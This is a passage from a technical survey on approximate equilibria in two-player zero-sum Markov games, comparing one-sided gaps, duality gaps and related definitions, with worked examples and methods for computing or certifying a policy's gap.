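In both lines, the first step holds because no policy earns more than V* against y*, the second because x has a gap of at most ε, and the third because L(x) is the lowest payoff x can get. The first line shows that the max player gains at most ε by deviating from (x, y*), and the second shows the same for the min player, so (x, y*) is an ε-equilibrium.

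This justifies calling x a "one-sided ε-approximate NE", since x is one half of an ε-equilibrium. The other half can be any optimal policy for the opponent. The argument only uses the existence of such a policy, so nobody has to compute it.

The same reasoning works for two imperfect policies, even if different people found them by different methods. If x has gap ε₁ and y has gap ε₂, then

V^{x',y} ≤ V* + ε₂ ≤ V^{x,y} + ε₁ + ε₂,

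V^{x,y} ≤ V* + ε₂ ≤ V^{x,y'} + ε₁ + ε₂,

so (x, y) is an (ε₁+ε₂)-equilibrium. When both gaps are at most ε, the pair is a 2ε-equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues state their guarantees for pairs in this doubled form.

No smaller bound holds in general. Take the matrix with rows (−ε₁, 0) and (ε₂, 0), where the max player picks the row and the min player picks the column. The value is 0, because row 2 guarantees at least 0 and column 2 always gives 0. Row 1 has gap ε₁ and column 1 has gap ε₂. If the players choose row 1 and column 1, the payoff is −ε₁, and the max player gains the full ε₁ + ε₂ by switching to row 2.

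Combining policies in this way requires a zero-sum game, because only then does each policy have a gap that doesn't depend on the other. In *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) have one planner compute all the players' policies together. They leave aside the case where each player computes an equilibrium separately, since the players may arrive at different ones.

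### From a pair to a single policy

Now suppose that (x, y) is an ε-equilibrium. Then

V* ≤ U(y) ≤ V^{x,y} + ε ≤ L(x) + 2ε.

The first step holds because the max player can get at least V* against y. The second holds because the max player gains at most ε by deviating, and the third because the min player gains at most ε by deviating. So x has a gap of at most 2ε, and by symmetry so does y. The duality gap, which is the sum of these two gaps, is also at most 2ε, so at least one of the policies has a gap of at most ε, but the definition doesn't determine which.

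Subramanian and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game the payoff of an ε-equilibrium (x, y) satisfies V^{x,y} ≥ V* − ε. Here V^{x,y} is the payoff of x against its partner y. An opponent tailored to x may lower that payoff by up to another ε, so the inequality does not bound the gap of x by ε.

The following one-round game shows that the factor 2 is sometimes necessary. The min player picks the column.

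| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −ε | −2ε |

The value is 0, because row 1 guarantees 0 and no entry is positive. At row 2 and column 1 the payoff is −ε. The max player can gain ε by moving to row 1, and the min player can gain ε by moving to column 2, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium. Yet the worst case for row 2 is −2ε, which gives it a gap of 2ε. (Adding 2ε to every entry brings the rewards into the range from 0 to 1 when ε is at most 1/2, and changes no gap or gain.)

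Column 1 is an optimal policy in this game, so even when the opponent plays optimally, an ε-equilibrium guarantees only a gap of at most 2ε. Row 2 has a gap of 2ε, but the max player loses only ε of it against column 1. The max player could recover that ε by changing policy, and the min player could gain the other ε by changing policy, so neither player's possible gain exceeds ε.

Swapping policies between two exact equilibria gives another exact equilibrium. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are only ε-equilibria, each policy can have a gap as large as 2ε, so the pair (x₁, y₂) is guaranteed only to be a 4ε-equilibrium. The matrix with rows (−ε, −2ε), (0, ε) and (0, 2ε) attains this bound. Row 1 with column 1 is an ε-equilibrium, and so is row 2 with column 2. At row 1 and column 2, the payoff is −2ε, and the max player can raise it to 2ε by moving to row 3.

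When errors are relative to the size of the payoffs, the factor is slightly larger. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) shows that for small ε, the two strategies in a relative ε-approximate equilibrium are within a factor of 1 + 3ε of optimal. Relative losses multiply instead of adding, so the total is slightly above 2ε but still within 3ε.

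### Running an algorithm twice with the roles switched

Like Zhao and colleagues, Daskalakis and colleagues note in a footnote that a second run with the roles switched produces a policy for the other player, which doubles the total work. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) also defines its goal for the max player alone and says that the definitions and techniques extend to the min player by symmetry. The first run produces x and the second produces y, each with a gap of at most ε, and the two policies need not have been trained against each other.

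A second run is necessary because the opponent's policy from the first run may have a large gap. In the method of Daskalakis and colleagues, the min player learns in much smaller steps than the max player, so the max player can stay close to a best response. Only the slow player's policies come with a guarantee. Suppose the slow player is the hider and has learned to toss a fair coin. Every seeker policy is then a best response, including always searching room 1, which has a gap of 0.909. In the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, the min player similarly learns a best response to x, and that response is used to measure how good x is.

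The remark about doubling the work holds only if someone can run the whole procedure twice. Zhao and colleagues already assume control of both players during training, so this adds no new requirement. Daskalakis and colleagues study players who learn independently, each seeing only the state and their own actions and rewards. Even these players have to agree in advance who will learn slowly. If two rivals learn by playing each other and never swap speeds, the fast learner gets no guarantee. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore say that the work doubles "from an *optimization perspective*".

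The algorithm's assumptions must also hold with the roles reversed. The bound of Daskalakis and colleagues depends on how hard it is to reach the states that matter when one player best-responds to the other. They use the larger of the two players' values for this difficulty, so one bound covers both runs. If the resources a method needs depend on only one player's number of actions, the second run could need much more or much less than the first.

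Running the algorithm once for each player at ε takes twice as many samples as a single run and gives each policy a gap of at most ε, which guarantees only a 2ε-equilibrium. To guarantee an ε-equilibrium, the algorithm can be run at ε/2 for each player. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples grows as ε⁻⁶, so each run at ε/2 needs 64 times as many samples as a run at ε, and the two together need 128 times as many. If each run succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, both succeed with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

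### Why a payoff close to V* proves nothing

The payoff of an ε-equilibrium is within ε of the game's value V*, but a trained pair whose payoff is close to V* may still be far from equilibrium. Both V* and the pair's payoff V^{x,y} lie between L(x) and U(y), and they can be equal however far apart those two bounds are.

Suppose play in the house with a cellar and no staircase begins upstairs with probability 10/11 and in the cellar with probability 1/11. The seeker always searches room 1 on either floor. The hider always picks room 1 upstairs and room 2 in the cellar. The seeker finds the hider at once upstairs and never in the cellar, so the average payoff is exactly 10/11, the value of the game. A hider who knew the seeker's policy would never be found, so L(x) is 0. A seeker who knew the hider's policy would always succeed immediately, so U(y) is 1. The duality gap is therefore 1, the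 largest possible in this game. The average payoff still equals the value because each player makes the worst possible mistake on both floors and these mistakes cancel in the average.

Zhang and colleagues treat the two questions separately for this reason. They estimate the game from samples and give the estimate to a planner, which returns a pair of policies. If the pair's payoff in the estimated game is close to that game's value, they can show that the pair's payoff in the real game is close to V*. To guarantee something about the policies themselves, they can either discard the planner's policies and solve a new matrix game at each state, using the estimated payoffs as entries, or keep the planner's policies under two extra conditions. Each policy must have a small one-sided gap in the estimated game, and small changes in the estimated game must change the policies only slightly.

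### Reading a paper's ε

Researchers use "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" to mean that ε bounds one policy's gap, each player's gain from deviating, or the duality gap. *OpenSpiel* (2019) bounds each player's gain, while *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) bounds the duality gap. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) switches to the duality gap for zero-sum games because this makes its results tighter. A duality gap of at most ε implies an ε-equilibrium, as *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states, but an ε-equilibrium may have a duality gap as large as 2ε.

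"Exploitability" is just as ambiguous. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), the exploitability of a single strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is its one-sided gap. Abe and Kaneko use the word for the whole duality gap of a pair. *OpenSpiel* and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) use it for half the duality gap, and *OpenSpiel* calls the whole gap NashConv. For the two biased players in the two-room game, the exploitability of the seeker alone is 0.0395, and that of the pair is 0.0679 if it means the whole gap or 0.0340 if it means half.

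The table shows what follows when a given quantity is at most ε.

| Quantity that is at most ε | In the two-room pair | Gap of x is at most | Duality gap is at most | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided gap of x | 0.0395 | ε | no bound unless y is known; ε if y is optimal | Zhao and colleagues; *The Power of Exploiter* |
| Larger of the two one-sided gaps | 0.0395 | ε | 2ε | *Approximate exploitability* |
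| Larger of the two gains from deviating | 0.0459 | 2ε | 2ε | Zhang and colleagues; Subramanian and colleagues; *OpenSpiel* |
| Duality gap | 0.0679 | ε | ε | Zhang; *Reinforcement Learning*; *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* |
| Half the duality gap | 0.0340 | 2ε | 2ε | "exploitability" in *OpenSpiel* |

The notation can also mislead. *Approximate exploitability* and *OpenSpiel* both write δ with a player's index and add the two players' values to get NashConv, but δ is a player's one-sided gap in *Approximate exploitability* and a player's gain from deviating in *OpenSpiel*. The totals agree in every zero-sum game, although the separate values usually don't. The scale may also differ because Subramanian and colleagues, like Renault and Sorin, multiply all payoffs by 1−γ.

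## Other definitions of approximate equilibrium and what each adds

Game theorists compared single strategies with the value of a game long before reinforcement learning. They call a strategy of the max player ε-optimal if it guarantees at least the value minus ε against every opponent. In a discounted zero-sum Markov game, this means that the strategy's one-sided gap is at most ε, so "one-sided ε-approximate NE" is a new name for ε-optimality. Three other definitions have similar names but can rank policies differently. One limits how much a player could gain by deviating, another limits how bad any action the policy uses may be, and the third limits how far a policy may be from an exact equilibrium.

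### ε-optimal strategies

The idea of ε-optimality arose in games where a player may have no optimal strategy, only ε-optimal ones. Hugh Everett gave an example in his 1957 study of what he called recursive games. One player hides a penny, heads up or tails up, and the other guesses which. A correct guess wins the penny and ends the game. A wrong guess of heads ends the game with no payment, and a wrong guess of tails leads to another round. If play goes on forever, nobody wins anything.

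A guesser who says heads with probability ε in every round wins with probability at least 1 − ε. If the penny always lies heads up, the guesser eventually says heads and wins. If it always lies tails up, the guesser fails only by saying heads too soon. The value of the game is therefore 1, but no strategy guarantees 1. A guesser who never says heads never wins if the penny always lies heads up, and one who might say heads in some round could lose if the penny lies tails up in that round.

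Adding a discount factor to Everett's game gives the game with an irrational value that Renault solves. The guesser then has an optimal policy, which is to say heads with probability 0.24 at γ = 0.9, and this probability falls to 0 as γ approaches 1. Everett's undiscounted game has no optimal strategy, so ε is unavoidable there, but in a discounted game ε measures only the error left by computation or learning.

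*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) uses the same condition for long-run average payoffs. Searching for "ε-optimal" can therefore turn up earlier results on the one-sided gap, but readers need to check how the payoffs are added up.

### Radner's ε-equilibrium

The economist Roy Radner used ε-equilibria in 1980 to study collusion between firms that compete for a long but finite time.

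Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price in each of T rounds. Each earns 2 per round if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. A firm's payoff is its average earnings per round. In every exact equilibrium, both firms charge the low price in every round. The low price always earns more in the last round, so neither firm can be rewarded there for charging the high price in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

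Suppose each firm charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price from then on. The best deviation is to undercut in the last round, which earns the firm 1 more, or 1/T per round on average. With 100 rounds, this pair of strategies is a 0.01-equilibrium in which both firms earn twice as much as in any exact equilibrium. If finding and adopting a better strategy costs a firm more than 0.01 per round, collusion can last.

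In a zero-sum game a small ε cannot change the outcome this much, because the payoff of an ε-equilibrium stays within ε of V* and each of its policies has a gap of at most 2ε. Radner's notion adds a test of whether two particular players have much reason to change their policies.

### Well-supported equilibria

An ε-equilibrium limits a player's average loss over the actions the player might draw. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) also defines a stricter version, the ε-well-supported equilibrium, in which every action a player uses with positive probability must earn within ε of the best action against the other players' strategies.

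Two small games show how the definitions differ. In both, the max player chooses between two rows, the min player has only one column, and the optimal policy is to play row 1. Distance here means the amount of probability that must move to turn a policy into the optimal one.

| Game and policy | One-sided gap | Worst loss from an action in use | Distance from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows worth 0 and −1; row 2 with probability ε | ε | 1 | ε |
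| Rows worth 0 and −δ; always row 2 | δ | δ | 1 |

If the rows are worth 0 and −1, a policy that plays row 2 with probability 0.01 has a gap of 0.01, but it is not well supported at any tolerance below 1, because row 2 is worth 1 less than row 1. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out occasional disastrous moves, and a designer who cannot accept them has to check each action individually.

A well-supported equilibrium is always an ordinary one with the same ε, because the average of losses that are each at most ε is also at most ε. The converse fails, but in a matrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1, any ε-equilibrium in mixed strategies can be converted into a well-supported equilibrium with a tolerance of 3√ε. Each player's average loss is at most ε, so the actions that lose more than √ε have a total probability of at most √ε. Deleting those actions from both strategies and scaling up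 the remaining probabilities moves at most √ε of each player's probability, which changes the payoff of any opposing action by at most √ε. An action that was within √ε of the best is now within 3√ε, since its own payoff may have fallen by √ε while the best payoff rose by √ε. For example, a 0.0001-equilibrium becomes a well-supported equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.03.

This condition has no obvious version for a single policy, because whether an action is nearly best depends on the opponent. In the two-room game, a seeker who always searches room 1 would pass a test against the fair-coin hider with a tolerance of 0, despite having a gap of 0.909. Testing against a best response to the seeker's policy doesn't work either. Every hider is a best response to the optimal fair-coin seeker, including one who always picks room 1. Against that hider, searching room 1 is worth 1 and searching room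 2 is worth 0.818, so the optimal seeker would fail at any tolerance below 0.18.

### Distance to an exact equilibrium

Etessami and Yannakakis studied the requirement that the strategies be close to those of an exact equilibrium. The game with rows worth 0 and −δ shows that a small gap does not imply this. With δ = 0.001, always playing row 2 loses only 0.001, but the optimal policy never plays row 2.

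Closeness does imply a small gap, although discounting makes the bound loose. Suppose that in every state, x differs from some optimal policy x* by at most d of probability. Fix any opponent y, and let D be the most that x loses relative to x* from any starting state. The difference in the current action costs at most d/(1−γ), because every action is worth between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The difference in later play costs at most γD. Hence

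D ≤ d/(1−γ) + γD, so D ≤ d/(1−γ)².

Since x* guarantees V*, the gap of x is at most d/(1−γ)², or 100d at γ = 0.9. The actual gap can be far smaller. For example, a seeker who picks room 1 with probability 0.6 has d = 0.1 and a gap of 0.040.

Converting a small gap into a small distance from equilibrium requires a constant that depends on the game. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (Song, Lee and Yang, 2023) uses an inequality from Gilpin and colleagues (2012) for this. In each local game with V* as the estimate of future value, the duality gap of a pair of mixed strategies is at least c times the pair's Euclidean distance from the set of equilibria, for some c > 0.

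This inequality also bounds the distance for a single policy x. If the min player's half of the pair is optimal, the duality gap in the local game at s is just the shortfall of x there. That shortfall is at most the gap of x in the whole game from s. The local game pays V* after the first move, which is at least as much as x itself guarantees from then on, so x does no worse in the local game than in the whole game. It follows that

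distance of x from optimal play at s ≤ (gap of x from s) / c.

In the two-room game, the local game has entries of 1 and 0.818, so moving the seeker's probability q away from 1/2 by d lowers the guaranteed payoff there by 0.18d. A seeker with a gap of 0.01 therefore has a q within 0.055 of 1/2, though the largest possible distance is actually about 0.03.

No single constant works for every game. When the rows are worth 0 and −δ, a policy with gap g can play row 2 with probability g/δ, so the bound becomes useless as δ shrinks. Near-ties between good and bad actions are common in large games, and finding them all requires knowing V* accurately, which researchers usually don't.

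Exact optimal policies can also be much harder to compute than policies with a small gap. Hansen and Nie (2025) report in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that Etessami and Yannakakis proved that computing optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum stochastic games is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. That problem is to decide whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given number, and it has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

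Distance is the right measure for someone who wants to know what optimal play looks like, such as a poker analyst asking how often a perfect player would bluff. The gap is enough for someone who only wants to avoid losing, because making the distance small as well would take extra work on choices that barely affect the payoff.

### The papers credited with the one-sided version

Of the five earlier papers that Zhao and colleagues say used their one-sided measure, only the one by Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich did. As described above, it judges a single policy by its worst-case payoff. The other four define approximate equilibrium for all the players together.

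- Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, compute an equilibrium of any two-player game with an additive error of about 0.38.
- Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, work with many players, each of whom plays a separate two-player game against each neighbour in a network. They calculate how much every player could gain by deviating and require the largest of these gains to be at most ε.
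- Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, require a pair of mixed strategies to be an ε-equilibrium.
- Babichenko and Rubinstein require every player's strategy to be within ε of a best response to the others.

Crediting these four papers is therefore only loosely accurate. They all allow an additive error ε in an equilibrium condition, but their games need not be zero-sum, so there is generally no value V* from which to subtract a worst-case payoff. The ε-optimal strategies of stochastic game theory are much closer precursors, as are the measures of Littman and of Perolat and colleagues.

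The slip does not affect the theorems of Zhao and colleagues, who write out the quantity they bound. But it could mislead a reader who follows the references, because some of these papers prove that approximate equilibria are hard to find. Göös and Rubinstein, for example, study two players with N actions each, who know only their own payoffs and must find an ε-equilibrium by exchanging messages. They prove that for some constant ε this takes almost N² bits, about as many as sending a whole payoff matrix. In a zero-sum game the players need no messages, because each can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own and compute an optimal strategy alone.

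### Games without opposed interests

In the battle of the sexes game, Anna and Ben want to spend the evening together, but Anna prefers the opera and Ben prefers football. If both go to the opera, Anna gets 2 and Ben gets 1. If both go to the football, Anna gets 1 and Ben gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0.

| Anna's probability of choosing opera | Payoff she guarantees | Her payoff in the equilibrium with this strategy |
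|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | no such equilibrium |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anna can guarantee herself at most 2/3, while the equilibria pay her 2, 1 or 2/3, so no single number can serve as V*. If we measure her strategies against the 2/3 she can guarantee, always choosing opera has a shortfall of 2/3 because it guarantees her 0, although it is her strategy in her favourite equilibrium. Choosing opera with probability 1/3 has no shortfall but is not part of any equilibrium. If Ben also plays his safest strategy, choosing football with probability 1/3, each gets 2/3 on average, and either could get 4/3 by switching to always choosing their own favourite event. Each player can therefore gain 2/3 even though neither strategy has a shortfall, so the conversions between gaps and ε-equilibria fail.

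The worst case is a poor guide here because Ben has no wish to hurt Anna, but it is still what she can secure whatever he does. Hansen and colleagues note that their results for zero-sum games extend in this sense to games with many players if all the other players are treated as a single opponent. But this guarantee does not show whether Anna's strategy suits what Ben will actually do. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives the lack of a common value function as one reason to expect these games to be harder than zero-sum ones.

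The usual goal is then an ε-equilibrium of all the players, which is much harder to compute. Linear programming solves zero-sum matrix games efficiently, but finding an exact equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A typical problem is to find the end of a path in an enormous network of separate one-way paths, given the start of one. Following that path will reach an end but may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

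Rough approximate equilibria are easy to find. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an older method for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The method starts with any row, finds the column player's best response to it, and then finds the row player's best response to that column. The column player plays that column, and the row player plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. Each player's action is then a best response to the other's with probability 1/2 and loses at most 1 otherwise, so neither player can gain more than 1/2 by deviating.

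Progress below 1/2 has been slow. Li and Li report successive guarantees of about 0.38, 0.364 and 0.3393, the last of which stood for fifteen years before others reached 1/3. Their own algorithm, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and refined, lowers this to about 0.3095. For symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and interchangeable payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) reaches about 0.293. For well-supported equilibria, which seem even harder to approximate, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) achieves 1/2.

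These errors are much larger than the ones in this subject, since 0.3095 is almost a third of the range of payoffs. For any fixed ε, a known method takes roughly n^(log n) time for n actions, which grows faster than any polynomial. Rubinstein showed that for small enough ε no method is much faster, assuming that PPAD problems require exponential time in the worst case.

Learning by repeated play has a similar limit. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) considers learning rules in which players adapt to the play they observe without knowing each other's payoffs. Two players can simulate such a rule by sending each other their moves, so the lower bounds on communication also limit how quickly it can converge. In some general two-player games, the number of rounds must therefore grow at least as a power of the number of actions. Smooth fictitious play, in which players respond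 to the opponent's past behaviour with some randomness, avoids this limit in zero-sum games.

Markov games add their own difficulties. Hansen and Nie study discounted games in which only one of the two players has a choice in each state. In the zero-sum case, both players have optimal stationary policies that never randomise. For general-sum games of this kind, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below about 0.0006 when payoffs are scaled to between 0 and 1.

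A weaker equilibrium isn't always easier to compute. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random signal may coordinate the players' strategies, and no player gains by committing in advance to ignore it. Independent learners can find such equilibria efficiently in matrix games. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that, in discounted Markov games, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sufficiently accurate coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only polynomially many policy profiles. Their proof relies on the same assumption about PPAD as Rubinstein's.

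### Games without discounting

The Big Match shows how much the one-sided gap can depend on the discount factor. In that game, waiting is rewarded only against right, and committing only against left. The value is 1/2 for every γ when discounted totals are multiplied by 1−γ.

Suppose the max player keeps the optimal policy for γ = 0.9, which commits with probability 1/11 in each round, while the discount factor rises. An opponent who always picks right limits the payoff to 0.091 at γ = 0.99 and 0.010 at γ = 0.999, and the policy's gap grows from 0 to 0.409 and then to 0.490. A reported gap therefore applies only to the discount factor used to compute it.

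When the payoff is the long-run average, every stationary policy has the largest possible gap. If the policy ever commits, an opponent who always picks right makes the final reward 0, and if it never commits, an opponent who always picks left keeps every reward at 0. Letting the policy depend on time does not help. Near-optimal strategies exist, but they must depend on the opponent's past actions.

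Blackwell and Ferguson found such strategies. In one of them, the max player fixes a number N and tracks k, how many more times the opponent has picked right than left. In each round, the max player commits with probability 1/(N + k + 1)². If the opponent keeps picking left, waiting earns nothing, but k falls and the max player soon commits and receives 1 forever. If the opponent keeps picking right, waiting earns 1 per round, and k rises, which makes committing so unlikely that the max player waits forever with probability N/(N+1). The strategy guarantees a long-run average of at least N/(2N+2) against every opponent. With N = 49 this is 0.49, so the one-sided gap is at most 0.01.

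Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, for any ε > 0, a player has a single strategy that is ε-optimal in all sufficiently long games, with the payoff averaged over the rounds. This matters when the player doesn't know how long the game will last, because a policy tuned to the wrong length can fail as badly as the policy above.

These strategies need more memory as the game goes on. The count k can take more and more values, and the general strategies of Mertens and Neyman use a number of memory states proportional to the number of rounds n. Hansen and colleagues reduce this to about log n. They also prove that if the opponent can see the current memory state, strategies with a fixed number of memory states guarantee essentially nothing in the long run in the Big Match. If the memory is private and the player also has a clock, a fixed number is enough.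 A claim about the worst case in an undiscounted game must therefore state whether the opponent can see the player's memory. This question does not arise for the stationary policies of discounted games.

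## Computing the gap, or bounding it when the game is too large

Someone who knows the rules of a Markov game can compute the one-sided gap of a policy x by subtracting its worst-case value L(x) from the game value V*. L(x) is much easier to find than V* because it requires solving a decision problem for one player rather than a game. In games as large as poker or Go, both calculations are enormous, so testers usually settle for a bound.

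### Finding the value

The standard method, value iteration, starts with an estimate of 0 for every state and applies the Shapley operator T once per round by solving the local game at every state.

Lagoudakis and Parr write the local game at state s as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its unknowns are the max player's probabilities u(a) and a number v:

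maximise v, subject to

Σ u(a) Q_V(s,a,b) ≥ v for every action b of the min player,

Σ u(a) = 1, and u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a.

The constraints keep v at or below what the mixture u earns against every reply, so the largest possible v is the value of the local game. Every linear program has a companion program called its dual, whose solution here is an optimal mixed strategy for the min player. Solvers normally return both solutions. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI produced a strongly polynomial method for linear programming in 2026. The number of arithmetic operations in such a method depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on the size of the numbers in them.

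Since T shrinks distances by a factor of γ and V* is at most 1/(1−γ), the error after k rounds is at most γ^k/(1−γ). This bound first drops below 0.01 after 66 rounds at γ = 0.9, 917 at γ = 0.99, and 11,508 at γ = 0.999. No smaller bound holds for every game, because if every action always pays 1, the estimate after k rounds is too low by exactly γ^k/(1−γ).

In the two-room game, each round replaces the estimate V by (1 + 0.9V)/2.

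| Round | Estimate | True error | Bound fixed in advance | Bound from the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.409 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.184 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.083 | 7.3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.037 | 6.6 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.908 | 0.0007 | 3.9 | 0.008 |

Each round multiplies the error by 0.45 instead of 0.9, because half the rounds end in a match, and the error is below 0.01 after six rounds. The advance bound cannot account for this faster decrease.

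The last column comes from a stopping rule that can. Let r be the largest change at any state when T is applied to an estimate V. Since V* = TV*,

‖V* − V‖ ≤ ‖TV* − TV‖ + ‖TV − V‖ ≤ γ‖V* − V‖ + r,

and therefore ‖V* − V‖ ≤ r/(1−γ). The new estimate TV is closer by another factor of γ, so its error is at most γr/(1−γ), which is nine times the last change at γ = 0.9. Under this rule the calculation stops after nine rounds.

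Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, also give the reverse inequality, that r is at most (1+γ) times the error of V. (They write γ for what is 1−γ here.) The error therefore lies between r/(1+γ) and r/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 these bounds differ by a factor of 19, so the rule can be very conservative, but it never stops too early.

### Finding the worst case of a fixed policy

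Once x is fixed, the max player's randomness becomes part of the environment. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, write out the decision process that remains for the opponent. Its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over x:

r_x(s,b) = Σ x(a|s) r(s,a,b) and P_x(s'|s,b) = Σ x(a|s) P(s'|s,a,b).

The worst-case value is the one solution of

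L(s) = min over b of [ r_x(s,b) + γ Σ P_x(s'|s,b) L(s') ].

Each state now requires only a minimum over the min player's actions, with no matrix game to solve. The right-hand side is again a contraction, so value iteration works with the same stopping rule.

Policy iteration gives an exact answer. It starts with any reply for each state, solves the linear equations for the payoff, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. Suppose the seeker picks room 1 with probability 0.6, and the starting reply is for the hider to always pick room 1. The payoff is then 0.6/0.64 = 0.9375. Hiding in room 2 for one round would lower it to 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9375, about 0.906, so the hider switches. Always picking room 2 gives 0.4/0.46, about 0.870, and hiding in room 1 for one round would raise that to 0.913. No switch helps, so L(x) is 0.870 and the gap is 0.909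 − 0.870, which is 0.040 when computed from the unrounded values.

Policy iteration can be slow when γ is very close to 1. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) cites a proof that the usual version's number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states if γ is not fixed, even with a single player and no randomness. Linear programming, by contrast, takes polynomial time for any γ. It finds the largest L that satisfies L(s) ≤ r_x(s,b) + γ Σ P_x(s'|s,b) L(s') for all s and b. If the game and x contain only rational numbers, L(x) is rational too, even in games where V* is irrational.

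An error in V* passes straight into the gap. Value iteration from 0 approaches V* from below, because rewards are never negative, so subtracting L(x) too early makes a policy look better than it is. After four rounds in the two-room game, this would give the 0.6 seeker a gap of 0.872 − 0.870 = 0.002, about a twentieth of the true figure. After three rounds the result would be −0.043, which is impossible. Anyone testing whether a gap is below 0.01 therefore needs V* to well within 0.01. (How the error affects a policy derived from the estimate is a separate question.)

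The two calculations can also alternate. Lagoudakis and Parr describe a method that computes the worst-case value of the current policy, uses it as the estimate in every local game, and adopts the max player's optimal mixtures in those games as the next policy. From the 0.6 seeker, one step leads to the fair coin, which is optimal. Each step requires fully solving the opponent's decision problem, so researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. One such method, the Filar–Tolwinski algorithm, has a published proof of optimality, but Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) found that it can loop forever even in small games. Their replacement always converges, and in their tests it outperformed other convergent methods by several orders of magnitude.

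### Certifying a gap without knowing V*

For any min-player policy y, the duality gap U(y) − L(x) is an upper bound on the gap of x, and computing it does not require V*. A second policy x' for the max player gives a lower bound, because V* is at least L(x'). Hence

L(x') − L(x) ≤ gap of x ≤ U(y) − L(x).

Suppose x is the 0.6 seeker, y is a hider who picks room 1 with probability 0.55, and x' is a seeker who picks room 1 with probability 0.48. Then L(x) = 0.870, U(y) = 0.924 and L(x') = 0.902, so the gap of x is between 0.033 and 0.055. Better choices of y and x' narrow this range. If both pick room 1 with probability 0.5, the lower and upper bounds both equal 0.040.

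A bad y can make the upper bound large even when x is good. Against the hider who always picks room 1, U(y) = 1, and the bound for the 0.6 seeker is 0.130. A tester can try many hiders and keep the lowest U(y), since each one gives a valid bound.

Value iteration supplies candidates for y without extra computation, because the dual of each linear program gives the min player's mixture. In the two-room game, the first round already yields a fair coin flip for each player. Two best-response calculations then give L(x) = U(y) = 10/11, which proves that both policies are optimal, although the estimate of the value is still 0.5. Certifying the policies can therefore take much less computation than running value iteration until its estimate converges.

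A sceptic can check a certificate without solving any optimisation problem. Suppose someone claims that x guarantees at least ℓ(s) from each state s. It is enough to confirm that

ℓ(s) ≤ r_x(s,b) + γ Σ P_x(s'|s,b) ℓ(s') for every s and b.

If this holds, applying the opponent's minimising operator to ℓ never lowers it. Repeated application converges to L(x), so L(x) is at least ℓ. For the 0.6 seeker, take ℓ = 0.86 in the state "playing" and 0 in "over". The right-hand side is 0.910 if the hider picks room 1 and 0.864 if the hider picks room 2. Both exceed 0.86, so L(x) is at least 0.86 in "playing". The same test with the inequality reversed and a maximising operator confirms an upper limit on U(y).

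*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses the enclosure to build an algorithm for discounted games with alternating moves and no chance. The algorithm keeps one policy for each player and computes L(x) and U(y) from every state. It then solves an auxiliary problem centred halfway between L(x) and U(y), and changes an action only where the solution indicates a better guarantee. Each round at least halves the largest distance between U(y) and L(x), so seven rounds reduce a distance of 1 to below 0.01. The algorithm stops when the distance is exactly zero.

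### How hard V* is to compute

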